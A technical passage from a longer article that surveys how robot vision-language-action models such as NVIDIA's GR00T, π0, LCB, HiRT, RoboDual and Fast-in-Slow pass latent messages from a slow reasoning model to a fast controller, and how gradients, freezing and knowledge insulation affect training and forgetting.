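The next version added a training target from the future. NVIDIA's *Gr00t-N1.5* (2025) describes a second loss, called FLARE, that pulls some of the model's internal activations towards the embedding of a later image. NVIDIA gave it a weight of 0.2 beside the flow-matching loss:

*L* = *L*_flow + 0.2 *L*_FLARE.

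This loss lets the model learn from human videos that have no action labels. N1.5 succeeded in 15% of trials with objects it had never seen, and in 55% after further training that included human videos of those objects. Like latent actions, the embedding of a later image is available only in a recording, so System 2 cannot send it while the robot is working.

Latent actions may matter less in N1.7. Its training data include 20,854 hours of first-person video, and NVIDIA describes recordings with hand tracking, which can be used to calculate how the hands moved.

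N1.7 does, however, use a learned code as a message when it is paired with SONIC, a whole-body controller for humanoids. The action model outputs compact latent tokens, which SONIC turns into commands for the legs, arms and hands. Engineers can't read these tokens or the message from the reasoning model to the action model, though they can read the tokens' equivalent in Helix 02.

### How the message changed from N1 to N1.7

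All four versions send an embedding for every image and text token to a diffusion transformer, which reads them by cross-attention. The versions differ in where the embeddings come from and how they are processed before reaching the transformer.

| Version | VLM | Layer used | Extra transformer layers before System 1 | Layers in the diffusion transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 (March 2025) | Eagle-2 | 12 | 0 | 16 |
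| N1.5 (June 2025) | Version of Eagle 2.5 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| N1.6 (December 2025) | Cosmos-2B variant | 16 | 0 | 32 |
| N1.7 (April 2026) | Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 16 | 4 | 32 |

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.6* (2025) calls the VLM in N1.6 a Cosmos variant, while the model description in *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1*, a version adapted to picking up apples, calls the same VLM Eagle.

The extra layers let the embeddings exchange information after they leave the VLM. NVIDIA froze the entire VLM in N1.5, so the embeddings had to be adapted outside it. The company credits the freezing, along with a simpler link from the vision encoder to the language model, with much better language following. N1.6 dropped the extra layers and instead trained the top four layers of the VLM. Both versions therefore have four trainable layers between the frozen part of the VLM and the action model. The main difference is that these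 layers start from scratch in N1.5 and from the VLM's own weights in N1.6. N1.7 went back to separate layers.

NVIDIA has not published a comparison that shows which arrangement works better. Between N1.5 and N1.6, it also changed the VLM, doubled the number of layers in the action model and added thousands of hours of data.

On a real humanoid, GR00T N1 succeeded in 76.8% of trials on average, against 46.4% for Diffusion Policy, an established method that NVIDIA trained on the same demonstrations. But GR00T N1 had far more pretraining, so this comparison also doesn't show how much sending many embeddings helps.

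One of NVIDIA's observations shows how much of the robot's behaviour lies outside the language model. Before training GR00T N1 on specific tasks, NVIDIA instructed it to put a red apple, placed to the left of its hands, in a basket. It picked up the apple with its left hand, passed it to the right and dropped it in the basket, with somewhat jerky movements. After training on demonstrations that used only the right hand, it failed at the same task. The language model's weights were the same both times, so changes in the vision encoder or the action model must have caused the failure.

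### Reading every layer: π0

GR00T's designers have to choose one layer of the VLM. π0, the model that caught the falling pen, avoids this choice by letting its action model attend to the VLM at every layer. OpenTau, an open-source code library, describes the method in its implementation of a later π model. At each layer, the code joins the queries, keys and values of the two networks. For the action tokens, the result is

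softmax(*Q*_a [*K*_v; *K*_a]ᵀ / √*d*) [*V*_v; *V*_a],

where the subscript v marks the VLM, a marks the action model, and the semicolon means that one matrix sits on top of the other. The message is therefore a stack of keys and values from all depths of the VLM. The action model's early layers get information that is still close to the pixels and words, and its later layers get information that the VLM has processed further.

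This design requires each layer of the action model to have a partner in the VLM, with keys of the same length on both sides. *GR00T N1* names flexibility as the advantage of its own method, since cross-attention works with almost any pair of networks. N1.7, for instance, joins 16 text layers to a diffusion transformer with 32 layers. GR00T can also stop the VLM before its last layer, whereas in OpenTau's implementation the action model uses all 34 VLM layers.

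In GR00T's cross-attention blocks, the attention weights on the VLM's embeddings always sum to 1, whereas in π0 the VLM's tokens and the action tokens share that total. An action token in π0 could therefore put 95% of its weight on the other action tokens and only 5% on the picture and the instruction. GR00T's design still does not guarantee that the robot follows the instruction, because a block can put most of its weight on an image patch of bare table.

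### What one vector has to leave out

The embeddings in N1.5 and later versions have 2,048 numbers each. The 64 embeddings of one image therefore contain 131,072 numbers, while a 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour values per pixel contains 150,528. Because the message is almost as large as the image, the VLM does not have to discard much. A single vector of the same width would be 64 times smaller. These counts are only a rough guide to how much information each message carries, since many of the numbers may be redundant.

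A single vector also defeats the purpose of cross-attention, which is to let each action token weight the inputs differently. Softmax over one score always gives a weight of 1, so every action token would receive the same value, whether the hand is closing on the apple or opening over the plate. Helix partly avoids this problem because it divides attention weight between its vector and image features, but the vector's content is still the same for every part of the movement.

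A VLM that produces a single vector has to encode in advance what the controller will need. For "put the apple on the plate", the vector must represent both objects at once, or change as soon as the hand has the apple. In GR00T, the image patches showing the apple and the plate have separate embeddings, so the action model can shift its attention from one to the other without new output from the VLM.

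Helix can work with a smaller message because its controller has its own cameras. GR00T N1's controller gets visual information only through the embeddings, so it can't use any detail of the scene that they lose.

Researchers can delete the embedding of the apple's square and see whether the arm still reaches for the apple, which is impossible with a single vector. But the VLM's layers mix information between tokens, so traces of the apple may remain in the embeddings of the surrounding squares and of the word "apple". The embeddings also carry information about the tomato, the wall and much else that the action model may never use.

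## Latent bridges in academic robot policies

Academic groups were joining VLMs to small controllers through learned vectors before Figure announced Helix. They worked in simulation or with one or two arms, and they published many details that Figure has not, including training losses, update rates and ablations. Each group started from a pretrained VLM whose embeddings no controller had learned to use, so training had to adapt one to the other. The designs differ mainly in whether they adapt the VLM's output to the controller or the controller to that output.

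### LCB and the ACT token

LCB, from May 2024, joins LLaVA, an open VLM, to a robot policy that can already follow short written instructions. It adds one token, ACT, to LLaVA's vocabulary and trains LLaVA to include it in the reply whenever someone asks for a movement. If asked to move the block nearest the bottom right corner to a block of a similar colour, LLaVA might write that it will move the blue cube to the blue moon, and then output ACT.

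LCB takes ACT's embedding from the last layer, *h*. A linear layer *W* converts it to the format the policy expects, and the policy π computes an action from the result and the current observation *o*ₜ:

*z* = *Wh*,  *a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, *z*).

Whether *z* agrees with the sentence that LLaVA writes is a separate question.

The new token also leaves the existing vocabulary unchanged. *From LLMs to Actions* argues that when a language model instructs a policy in ordinary words, training the two together can erase the model's ability to plan and reason.

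LCB is trained on robot recordings that templates turn into short conversations ending in ACT. For harder tasks, a program solved each task using the block positions recorded by the simulator. It produced 400 demonstrations for each reasoning task and 1,200 for each long task, such as sorting blocks by colour. In the long tasks, LLaVA also receives its previous answer so that it can learn whether to continue the current step, start the next one or stop. To stop, it outputs ACT once more, and the matching action is no movement.

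### A loss in three parts

LCB's training minimises

*L* = λ₁ *L*_policy + λ₂ *L*_LM + λ₃ *L*_CLIP,

where the λs set the weight of each part. *L*_policy is the error in the robot's actions. *L*_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and it teaches LLaVA when to output ACT. *L*_CLIP compares *z* with *e*, the embedding that CLIP's text encoder gives to a plain instruction for the movement, such as "move the blue cube to the blue moon". The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between the vectors,

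cos(*z*, *e*) = *z*·*e* / (‖*z*‖ ‖*e*‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way. A stop-gradient keeps *e* fixed, so only *z* moves. The paper prints the cosine itself as the loss, but minimising that would turn the vectors away from each other, so the actual loss presumably uses its negative.

LCB needs the CLIP term because 3D Diffuser Actor, one of the two policies it builds on, was trained to take instructions as CLIP embeddings. An embedding from a new token is unlikely to resemble them, so without the term the policy would at first receive input unlike anything in its training. The term gives LLaVA a target that the policy can already use. The paper calls the term necessary but reports no success rate without it.

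Staged training addresses the same mismatch. LCB first froze the policy and trained only LLaVA, because early errors would otherwise have caused large, unstable updates to both networks. It trained LLaVA with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them. The full training took about eight hours on eight data-centre graphics cards.

The CLIP alignment term also limits how much LCB can gain from using a latent. If *z* matched *e* perfectly, it would point in the same direction as the embedding of an English sentence, and only its length could carry additional information. The policy loss can pull *z* away from *e* where another vector gives better movements, but the alignment term pulls it back.

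### LCB against commands in words

The first tests used Language Table, a simulated tabletop where a robot pushes coloured blocks. LCB averaged an 80% success rate on the benchmark's original tasks, against 77% for the policy it builds on. According to the paper, this small gain may come from the flexibility of the latent and the extra capacity of a much larger network.

The harder tasks required the robot to sort several blocks or work out which block a description referred to. On these tasks, the paper compared LCB with three systems in which a VLM writes commands for the same policy. The first used LLaVA without further training. The second used GPT-4V, a leading commercial VLM at the time, with marks drawn over the image and worked examples in the prompt. The third used a LLaVA fine-tuned to write the kind of command the policy was trained to follow.

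LCB did better than all three on the sorting tasks. On the reasoning tasks, the fine-tuned LLaVA did about as well as an oracle that always gave the policy the correct sentence, and LCB matched or slightly exceeded that.

If a policy does better with a latent than with the correct sentence, the latent may carry useful information that the sentence lacks. But LCB's training can also improve the policy itself after the first stage, while the fine-tuned LLaVA was used with the original policy. A fairer test would give the original policy the same extra training, with correct sentences as input.

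In the sorting tasks, LLaVA ran once every 40 steps, and the policy used the same *z* in between. The paper found no significant benefit from running LLaVA more often. The blocks move only when the robot pushes them, a goal such as moving the red moon to the corner remains valid for many steps, and the policy receives its own observations of the blocks.

### The CALVIN result and a misprint

CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, gives a robot arm five instructions in a row and counts how many it completes before its first failure. LCB's designers trained it on three versions of the environment and tested it on a fourth, with instructions reworded by GPT-4. They compared LCB with 3D Diffuser Actor alone and with RoboFlamingo, which adapts a VLM to output actions at every step.

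| Tasks completed in a row | RoboFlamingo | 3D Diffuser Actor | LCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 62.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| At least 2 | 33.0% | 39.1% | 50.2% |
| At least 3 | 16.4% | 20.3% | 28.5% |
| At least 4 | 8.6% | 11.7% | 16.0% |
| All 5 | 4.6% | 6.1% | 9.9% |
| Average, as printed | 0.40 | 1.42 | 1.78 |
| Average, from the rows above | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.78 |

The average number of completed tasks must equal the sum of the five rates, because a run that completes three tasks counts once in each of the first three rows. The sums match the printed averages for LCB and 3D Diffuser Actor, but RoboFlamingo's rates add up to 1.246, so its printed average of 0.40 is almost certainly a mistake. Using the sum instead, LCB's average is about 43% higher than RoboFlamingo's, rather than more than four times as high.

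The comparison with 3D Diffuser Actor is more informative because LCB contains the same policy. Replacing CLIP's instruction embedding with LLaVA's latent raised the average by 0.36 tasks. LLaVA ran at every step in this test, so the gain did not depend on updating the latent less often.

### HiRT: a latent from an earlier image

*HiRT* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) includes the difference in speed between the VLM and the policy in training. The VLM is InstructBLIP, which has 7 billion parameters. An attention layer pools the VLM's last-layer embeddings into one vector, *x*. A policy of 35 or 150 million parameters then uses the latest *x* together with recent camera images.

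The vector enters the policy at several points. In the simulated tasks it changes how the vision network processes the image, through an operation called FiLM:

*H*′ = (*W*_γ *x*)·*H* + *W*_β *x*,

where *H* contains the image features and the two matrices are learned. The latent can thus strengthen the features that matter for the task, such as those for round red objects, before the policy chooses a movement. It also enters the last part of the policy, where the model computes the action. Without the conditioning layers beyond FiLM, success on familiar kitchen tasks fell from 80.8% to 64.2%. Giving the policy only the newest image, without the ones before it, cost more and left 58.8%.

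During training, Zhang and colleagues give the VLM a randomly chosen earlier image, while the policy gets the current one as well. A single imitation loss trains the policy fully and the VLM through LoRA. In one test they compared this method with training on matching images:

| VLM runs | Trained on matching images | Trained on earlier images |
|---|---|---|
| At every step (2 Hz control) | 96.7% | 94.2% |
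| Every 6 steps (13 Hz control) | 52.2% | 63.4% |

On familiar tasks, training on earlier images recovered 11 points of success rate, but the rate with the slower refresh was still about 31 points lower. On new tasks, the method recovered only 2.5 points. So LCB's finding that a 40-step refresh is harmless does not carry over to other robots and tasks.

In HiRT's best-known result, a real arm reached for objects moving at 1 centimetre per second and succeeded 75% of the time, against 48% for a VLM that output actions directly. HiRT ran at 9.8 Hz and the VLM at 4.1 Hz, but the objects moved only about 2.4 millimetres between the VLM's outputs, so a single delay seems too short to explain the failures. The VLM also took 9.3 seconds on a comparable task with still objects, against 6.2 for HiRT, so in the moving-object task its target had more time to move away.

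### DP-VLA: one message per instruction

DP-VLA runs its VLM once per instruction and reuses the resulting vector of 4,096 numbers until the next instruction. The VLM is OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA that other researchers had trained on robot recordings. It sees the first image from one camera. A small transformer then controls the arm using three live cameras and the robot's state, taking about 0.03 seconds per action.

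The VLM is frozen, so training changes only the controller's side. In RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, DP-VLA succeeded 57.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the same kind of transformer with a CLIP embedding of the instruction. OpenVLA alone succeeded 9.8% of the time, even after training on the same data. *A Dual Process VLA* suggests that OpenVLA's earlier training on real robots suited it poorly to simulation. If so, OpenVLA's latent was useful to a controller even though its own actions mostly failed.

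The paper also tested which embedding to send. The success rates in its main results are all multiples of 2%, so each task probably had 50 trials, which would give each average a margin of error of about 3 points.

| Embedding sent to the controller | Success |
|---|---|
| Average over the instruction's tokens | 53.3% |
| Last token of the instruction | 49.0% |
| First token of OpenVLA's action | 54.3% |
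| Last token of OpenVLA's action | 52.0% |

The paper argues for using the action tokens because they should contain more information about movement. But averaging over the instruction worked about as well, so the evidence for that explanation is weak. In another comparison, latents from the original OpenVLA gave 55.6%, while latents from the version trained on RoboCasa gave 51.2%. The extra training may have erased some of OpenVLA's general knowledge.

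A fixed message cannot signal the controller to start the next step of a task. DP-VLA did not need such a signal because RoboCasa's tasks are short, such as closing a drawer. Putting an apple on a plate and then washing the plate would require a new instruction between the two steps.

### RoboDual: a draft of the movement

*Towards Synergistic, Generalized, and Efficient Dual-System for Robotic Manipulation* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoboDual, which also uses OpenVLA but sends the controller OpenVLA's actions along with its latents. OpenVLA expresses each number in an action as one of 256 values between −1 and 1. The controller, a diffusion transformer with 20 million trainable parameters, attaches each of these rough actions to the noisy action for the same time step and refines both into a smooth movement. It reads the latents through cross-attention.

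The rough actions go out of date one by one, so after three steps the controller drops the first three and keeps the rest. In training, it receives observations up to a full chunk newer than OpenVLA's output. Bu and colleagues train OpenVLA first and the controller afterwards, so no error signal passes between them. Training the controller takes only eight GPU-hours.

An engineer can interpret the rough actions because each number corresponds to a known direction or to the gripper. They also seem to be the most useful part of the message. On CALVIN, Bu and colleagues credit them with raising the average number of completed tasks by 0.8, while removing only the latents that describe the task lowered that average by 0.14. The latents may matter more when the rough actions are poor.

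RoboDual completed an average of 3.66 CALVIN tasks in a row with the original instructions and 3.47 with reworded ones. Rewording hurt 3D Diffuser Actor far more, lowering its score from 3.27 to 1.42, and LCB's latent recovered only a fifth of that loss. RoboDual's advantage over LCB cannot be attributed only to what its reasoning model sends the controller, because that model, OpenVLA, had already been trained on a large collection of robot recordings, while LCB's LLaVA had not. The comparison also includes a previously published score of 0.40 for RoboFlamingo.

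On a real arm, RoboDual issued 15 actions a second, against 3.9 for OpenVLA alone. In each cycle, OpenVLA computed one action for eight steps ahead, and the controller then took eight steps of 0.035 seconds each. One OpenVLA pass at 3.9 Hz takes 0.256 seconds, so a cycle of eight actions takes 0.536 seconds, or 14.9 actions a second. The published rate is therefore consistent with two networks that take turns, unlike Helix's two, which run as parallel processes.

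### Fast-in-Slow: a controller made from the VLM

*Fast-in-Slow* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the VLM's last layers as the controller, whereas in the other designs a separate controller has to learn what the VLM's embeddings contain. The language model has 32 blocks of layers. In the slow pass, the image and the instruction go through the model, and an intermediate block supplies the latent. In the fast pass, only the last few blocks run, and their inputs are that latent, new images, a 3D point cloud, the robot's state and a noisy action.

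Those blocks had already learned to process embeddings from the blocks before them, though they did so to choose words. Two blocks, about a sixteenth of the language model, were enough, and using up to eight brought little further improvement.

The shared blocks have to do both jobs, so training adds a loss for each:

*L* = *L*_fast + *L*_slow.

The loss *L*_fast trains the model to remove noise from actions, while *L*_slow trains it to predict tokens that represent either actions or the steps of a plan. Without *L*_slow, success on ten simulated RLBench tasks fell from 69% to 62%. CogACT, a VLA that also has a 7-billion-parameter language model but runs both parts at every step, reached 61%.

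The model worked best with one slow pass for every four fast ones and did worse when the slow part ran every time, the opposite of what HiRT showed. Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit of running the slow part less often to the richer information the controller gets from observations at several moments.

The announced speed of 117.7 Hz is the number of actions per second. The controller produces actions in chunks of eight, so it runs about 15 times a second. When it produces one action at a time, the model reaches 21.9 Hz. With one new latent for every four controller runs, the latent is then updated about 5.5 times a second.

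### The five designs side by side

| Model | Message | Refreshed | What training changes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCB | One vector, from the ACT token | Every 40 steps on Language Table | The VLM first, then the policy too | 1.78 CALVIN tasks in a row with reworded instructions, against 1.42 |
| HiRT | One vector, pooled from the last layer | Adjustable, such as every 6 steps | Both, with one imitation loss | 75% with moving objects, against 48% |
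| DP-VLA | One vector of 4,096 numbers | Once per instruction | Only the controller | 57.3% on RoboCasa, against 47.6% |
| RoboDual | Rough actions and latents | Every 8 steps on the real arm | The VLM first, then only the controller | 3.66 CALVIN tasks in a row, against 3.27 |
| Fast-in-Slow | Embeddings from an intermediate block | Every 4 steps | The whole model, with two losses | 69% on RLBench, against 61% |

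The results come from different tasks and baselines, so they can't be used to rank the designs. Cui and colleagues list seven choices in building a dual-system model, from the VLM to the form of the latent, and these models differ in nearly all of them. The ablations within each paper are better evidence. The scores from 2024 are mainly of historical interest, since several of the baselines were weak even on their own benchmarks.

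### What changed in 2026

Newer work starts from stronger models and often tries to improve the message. In *Latent Bridge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how reusing old embeddings affects GR00T N1.6. With the VLM running at every step, the model succeeded in 96.6% of trials on LIBERO, the family of simulated tasks that includes LIBERO-Spatial. When the VLM ran only every two to four steps and the action model reused the VLM's last output in between, success fell to 34.3%.

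The embeddings hardly changed from one step to the next. Those of the instruction were almost identical, and even those from the VLM's final layers had a cosine similarity of about 0.95. The controller evidently depends on the small part that does change. GR00T's action model also has no camera input, so it has to work from an old image. The steps are also long enough that a successful trial took only about 19, so a delay of three steps covers about a sixth of the task.

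Liu and colleagues added a small network that predicts the change in the image embeddings:

*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ = *ẑ*ₜ + *B*(*ẑ*ₜ, *s*, *q*ₜ, *a*ₜ₋₁),

where *s* contains embeddings from the VLM's earlier layers, *q* is the robot's state and *a* its previous action. This takes 2 milliseconds, against 63 for the VLM, and it brought success back to 94.5%. For GR00T the network receives no new image. It can predict how the scene changes as the arm moves, but it has no way to detect that a person has moved the apple. The version for π0.5, a successor to π0, does process each new image with the VLM's vision encoder, and success stayed at 96.9%.

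Another approach, as in Leap-VLA, is to include the message's age. Dey, Van Gool and Paudel (2026), in *Asynchronous Robot Policies*, take keys and values from several layers of the VLM and compress them into a memory of fixed width:

*M* = Linear(Norm(*KV*)) + *P* + *E*(*d*).

*P* marks each entry's position, and *E*(*d*) encodes the age *d*. A controller with its own cameras reads *M* in every layer. In training, *d* is sometimes zero and otherwise a random number of steps up to a maximum. Dey and colleagues report that their VLM can run a tenth as often as normal with no significant loss.

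The fixed width also lets researchers enlarge the VLM without slowing the controller. Average success on LIBERO rose from 84.8% with a 1-billion-parameter language model to 89.3% with an 8-billion-parameter one, but did not improve with 14 billion. *RAVEL* (2026) combines the age of the VLM's output with a fast path for new images. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) reuses the VLM's output but always gives the action model the robot's current state.

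*UniFS* (2026) refreshes different layers of the VLM at different rates. The slowly changing latents enter the action model's early layers and the quickly changing ones enter its later layers, so the early layers do not have to run every time. The theoretical speed-up is about 2.6 times.

Several other models change what the latent vectors represent. *UniMPA* (2026) argues that generic embeddings leave a gap between reasoning and control, and adds a third network that predicts the physical changes the robot should bring about. In *CAC-VLA* (2026), the VLM predicts a latent action from the current image and instruction, and the action model is conditioned on it. *AcrossWAM1.0* (2026) turns a latent action into predicted image features of the scene a short time later. In the apple example, these features would describe how the plate should look once the apple is on it.

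*ZimaBlue* (2026) replaces the VLM's output with keys and values from a slow network that predicts future video. The fast network starts as a narrower copy of the slow one's first 12 layers. Fast-in-Slow also builds its controller from the slow model, but it shares the last layers instead of copying the first. ZimaBlue keeps the slow network frozen while the fast one trains, so again only the controller adapts.

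*VP-VLA* (2026) replaces the latent vector with marks drawn on the camera image. Its System 2 splits the task into steps and marks which object to grasp and where to put it. System 1 then works from the marked image, which a person can also look at.

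## Training through the latent: joint gradients, freezing and stop-gradients

If a robot reaches for the tomato when told to fetch the apple, training can correct the controller, the VLM or both. To correct the VLM, an error signal has to pass back from the action through the conditioning latent. That signal can train the VLM to send the information the controller needs, but it can also overwrite what the VLM learned from internet data. Developers disagree about how much of the VLM the signal should reach.

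### How an action error reaches the VLM

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss *L* would change if the weight changed slightly. By the chain rule, the gradient for the VLM's weights *θ* is a product of three factors, where *z* is again the latent and *â* the controller's action:

∂*L*/∂*θ* = ∂*L*/∂*â* · ∂*â*/∂*z* · ∂*z*/∂*θ*.

The gradient that trains the VLM is a product of three factors, which measure how the error depends on the action, how the action depends on the latent *z*, and how *z* depends on the VLM's weights. Suppose the hand closes to the left of the apple because *z* gives only a rough position. If the controller aims using a few of the numbers in *z*, the second factor is large for those numbers, and training changes the VLM until they give the position more exactly. The designers therefore don't have to decide in advance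 what *z* should contain.

The middle factor depends on the controller's weights, though, and these are usually random at the start. For example, a controller might compute *â* = 0.5*z*₁ − 2*z*₂ from a latent of two numbers, with the loss ½(*â* − *a*)². If the action is too large by 0.4, the gradient is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for *z*₁ and 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8 for *z*₂. Training pushes the second number four times as hard as the first only because its random weight is larger in magnitude. If the VLM used *z*₂ to tell apples from tomatoes, it loses some of that ability, and the robot gains very little.

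The middle factor can also be close to zero. A controller with its own cameras may learn to ignore *z*, and then almost no gradient reaches the VLM.

Figure trains both of Helix's networks in a single stage, backpropagating the error through the one latent vector that connects them. Figure mentions no frozen parts and no test of how much prior knowledge the VLM retains after this training.

Freezing keeps weights fixed, but the error can still pass back through them to trainable weights further upstream. A stop-gradient blocks the error from passing further back, though the weights upstream of it can still learn from another loss.

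*GR00T N1* describes its two systems as "jointly trained end-to-end", although NVIDIA kept the language model frozen in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Gradients passed through the frozen layers to the vision encoder, which NVIDIA did train. Training the encoder takes a lot of memory. On one A6000 graphics card, NVIDIA could use batches of up to 200 examples when training only the action model and its input and output layers, but at most 16 when it also trained the vision encoder.

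The last row of the table is a method from Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.

| Model or method | Does the action error reach the VLM? | What changes in the VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Helix | Yes, through one vector | Figure names no frozen part |
| π0 | Yes, at every layer | The pretrained weights |
| GR00T N1 | Yes, through the frozen language model | The vision encoder |
| GR00T N1.5 | No | Nothing |
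| GR00T N1.6 | Yes, during pretraining | The top four layers |
| Knowledge insulation | No | The pretrained weights, through a separate loss |

### What the VLM can forget

Besides random early gradients, the other cause of forgetting is the robot data. Recordings of cups and blocks don't test what a VLM knows about road signs, so training on them doesn't correct the weights when the VLM loses that knowledge.

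OpenVLA shows that the second cause is enough by itself, because it has no separate action model that could send back random gradients. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic, the VLM it started from. OpenVLA did worse in every domain except colour, and worst on traffic signs, arrows, public information signs and weather. Its knowledge of colour probably survived because robot tasks often depend on colour.

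*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports a larger loss, with the VLM Qwen3-VL falling from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, after training on robot data alone. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary image-and-question data did not prevent the decline. *TwinBrainVLA* concludes that robot training overwrites the VLM's semantic features. But guessing would score about 50%, so a score near zero more likely means that the model had stopped giving usable answers. The embeddings that a controller receives may have kept more of these features than the score suggests.

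The form of the robot data also matters. *Actions as Language* (2025) rewrites robot actions as text, so that they resemble the VLM's pretraining data, and trains the VLM with LoRA. The resulting model kept over 85% of the original VLM's performance on questions about images.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) concerns models that learn one task after another, so it does not necessarily contradict these findings. A robot could still fold towels after learning to make beds, even if it had lost the ability to recognize road signs long before.

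### What the GR00T results show about freezing

N1.5, with its fully frozen VLM, follows commands far better than N1. NVIDIA trained both designs from scratch on two simulated benchmarks and also compared the pretrained models on a real GR-1 humanoid. In the humanoid test, two fruits lay on a table and the robot had to move the fruit named in the command to a plate.

| Test | N1 | N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
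| Language Table, from scratch | 52.8% | 93.2% |
| Simulated GR-1 tasks with commands, from scratch | 36.4% | 54.4% |
| Real GR-1, chose the right fruit | 46.6% | 93.3% |
| Real GR-1, completed the task | 43.3% | 83.0% |

With two fruits to choose from, 46.6% is about chance. NVIDIA placed the target nearer the left or the right hand at random, so a robot that ignored the command and always used the same hand would have scored around 50%. NVIDIA doesn't give the number of trials, but the percentages for choosing the correct fruit would fit 14 and 28 out of 30, and guessing would almost never produce 28.

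N1.5's whole gain over N1 came from choosing the right fruit more often. Dividing task success by correct choices gives 93% for N1 and 89% for N1.5, so N1 did at least as well once the robot had chosen correctly.

N1's language model was also frozen during robot training, so it cannot have lost the meaning of words such as "apple". Freezing could therefore have helped only by protecting the vision encoder. If robot training had shifted N1's image embeddings, the frozen language model would have received inputs unlike those it was trained on. NVIDIA reports no test of this.

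N1.5 also has a newer VLM that NVIDIA tuned for grounding, which means finding the object a phrase describes. It has a simpler link between the vision encoder and the language model, extra layers before the action model, the FLARE loss and different pretraining data. The comparison on the real robot reflects the combined effect of all these changes.

The from-scratch tests are more informative because they remove the difference in robot pretraining data. They show that something in the N1.5 design improves language following, but not which part, because they compare whole designs. To isolate the effect of freezing, NVIDIA would have to train N1.5 twice on the same data, once with the vision encoder frozen and once with it trainable.

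NVIDIA credits the freezing and the simpler link in its description of the architecture, but in its closing discussion it credits better grounding, the FLARE loss and synthetic data. On NVIDIA's test of finding described objects in the humanoid's camera images, the new VLM scored 40.4, against 35.5 for a somewhat larger open model. There is no score for N1's VLM, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

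NVIDIA unfroze the top four layers of the VLM in N1.6, but it changed so much else at the same time that N1.6 does not settle the matter either. NVIDIA says that N1.6 learns faster than N1.5 but needs more careful tuning to avoid overfitting, and that following commands across many tasks remains difficult. It publishes no language-following rate for N1.6 to compare with the 93.3%.

### Knowledge insulation

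With knowledge insulation, the VLM can learn about movement without any training signal from the action model. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) trains the VLM to predict the robot's actions as tokens, as it would predict words. The tokens come from FAST, which compresses an action chunk by describing each joint's movement as a sum of slow and fast waves, rounding the size of each wave, and merging common sequences of the resulting numbers into single tokens. Meanwhile, the action model learns the same movements by flow matching.

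In π0, the action tokens use the VLM's keys and values at every layer. Knowledge insulation puts a stop-gradient, sg, around both:

softmax(*Q*_a [sg(*K*_v); *K*_a]ᵀ / √*d*) [sg(*V*_v); *V*_a].

The operator leaves the numbers as they are, so sg(*x*) = *x* and the robot moves exactly as it would without it. In training, however, its derivative counts as zero. *FineART* (2026) sets out the consequence. The VLM's tokens never attend to the action tokens, so the VLM can affect the flow-matching loss only through its keys and values. With both behind a stop-gradient,

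∂*L*_flow/∂*θ* = 0

for every weight *θ* of the VLM. The total loss is

*L* = *L*_tokens + *α* *L*_flow.

Driess and colleagues use *α* = 1 because each loss trains its own set of weights, which removes the trade-off that *α* normally sets between the two goals.

They consider the stop-gradient sensible only if the VLM also learns to predict actions, because otherwise nothing would train the VLM to encode what the action model needs in its embeddings. They also block attention between the action model and the FAST tokens, because those tokens encode the actions that the action model has to learn to predict.

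On the robot, only the action model produces movements. π0-FAST, which acts through tokens instead, needs about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement and took twice as long to clear a table.

In one example, π0 was told to put a spoon in a bin and grasped a piece of trash instead. Driess and colleagues then tested which part of their method helps. In a task of putting objects in a drawer, a version without the stop-gradient had trouble following commands. But in other tests, training on ordinary image-and-text data gave good language following even without the stop-gradient. That data was also particularly important for getting the robot to pick up the right object when it was new.

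Insulation also sped up training. π0 needed 7.5 times as many steps to reach similar performance on the table-clearing task. The extra tokens add about 20% to the computation per step, so π0 would still need roughly six times as much computation overall.

The evidence has limits. Physical Intelligence tested its own method, with ten trials per task for each policy. On DROID, a set of real tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09, so the difference could be chance. On four groups of LIBERO tasks, the two models' scores differed by at most 1.2 percentage points. The benefit seems largest where several actions are possible and the robot can identify the right one only from the command.

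*LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory robots, also uses knowledge insulation, to protect the VLM's knowledge of rare instruments. It sets *α* to 10. The flow-matching loss still trains a projection between the VLM and the action model, which can adapt the VLM's output to the controller. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents knowledge insulation as a remedy for the damage that an untrained action model can do.

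### Comparisons with fewer moving parts

Cui and colleagues rebuilt LCB's design and varied how they trained the VLM, while keeping the VLM and the policy the same. In one version, prompt tuning, the gradient passes back through the latent and every layer of the VLM, but the VLM's weights stay frozen and only the ACT token's input embedding changes.

| Training of the VLM | CLIP term in the loss | CALVIN tasks in a row | With reworded instructions |
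|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Yes | 3.30 | 1.46 |
| Frozen | No | 3.19 | – |
| Fine-tuned | Yes | 3.53 | 1.74 |
| Fine-tuned | No | 2.92 | – |
| Prompt tuning | Yes | 3.28 | 2.18 |
| Prompt tuning | No | 3.45 | 2.13 |

Three of the printed averages do not match the success rates beside them, so the table gives averages calculated from those rates.

With the CLIP term, fine-tuning the VLM did better than freezing it on both kinds of instruction, but without the term it did worse. The action error alone was therefore a poor training signal for the VLM, at least when the policy had already been trained on CLIP embeddings.

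Prompt tuning looks best with reworded instructions, but each of these averages comes from only 100 test sequences. On the full 1,000, a prompt-tuned model averaged 1.72, slightly below the 1.78 that LCB reported with a fine-tuned VLM. Cui and colleagues got a clearer gain by adding a loss for predicting the action directly from the latent through a few small layers. That raised the average to 2.26, with the VLM running once every ten steps. Like the FAST tokens, this loss adds information about movement to the latent without sending gradients through the controller.

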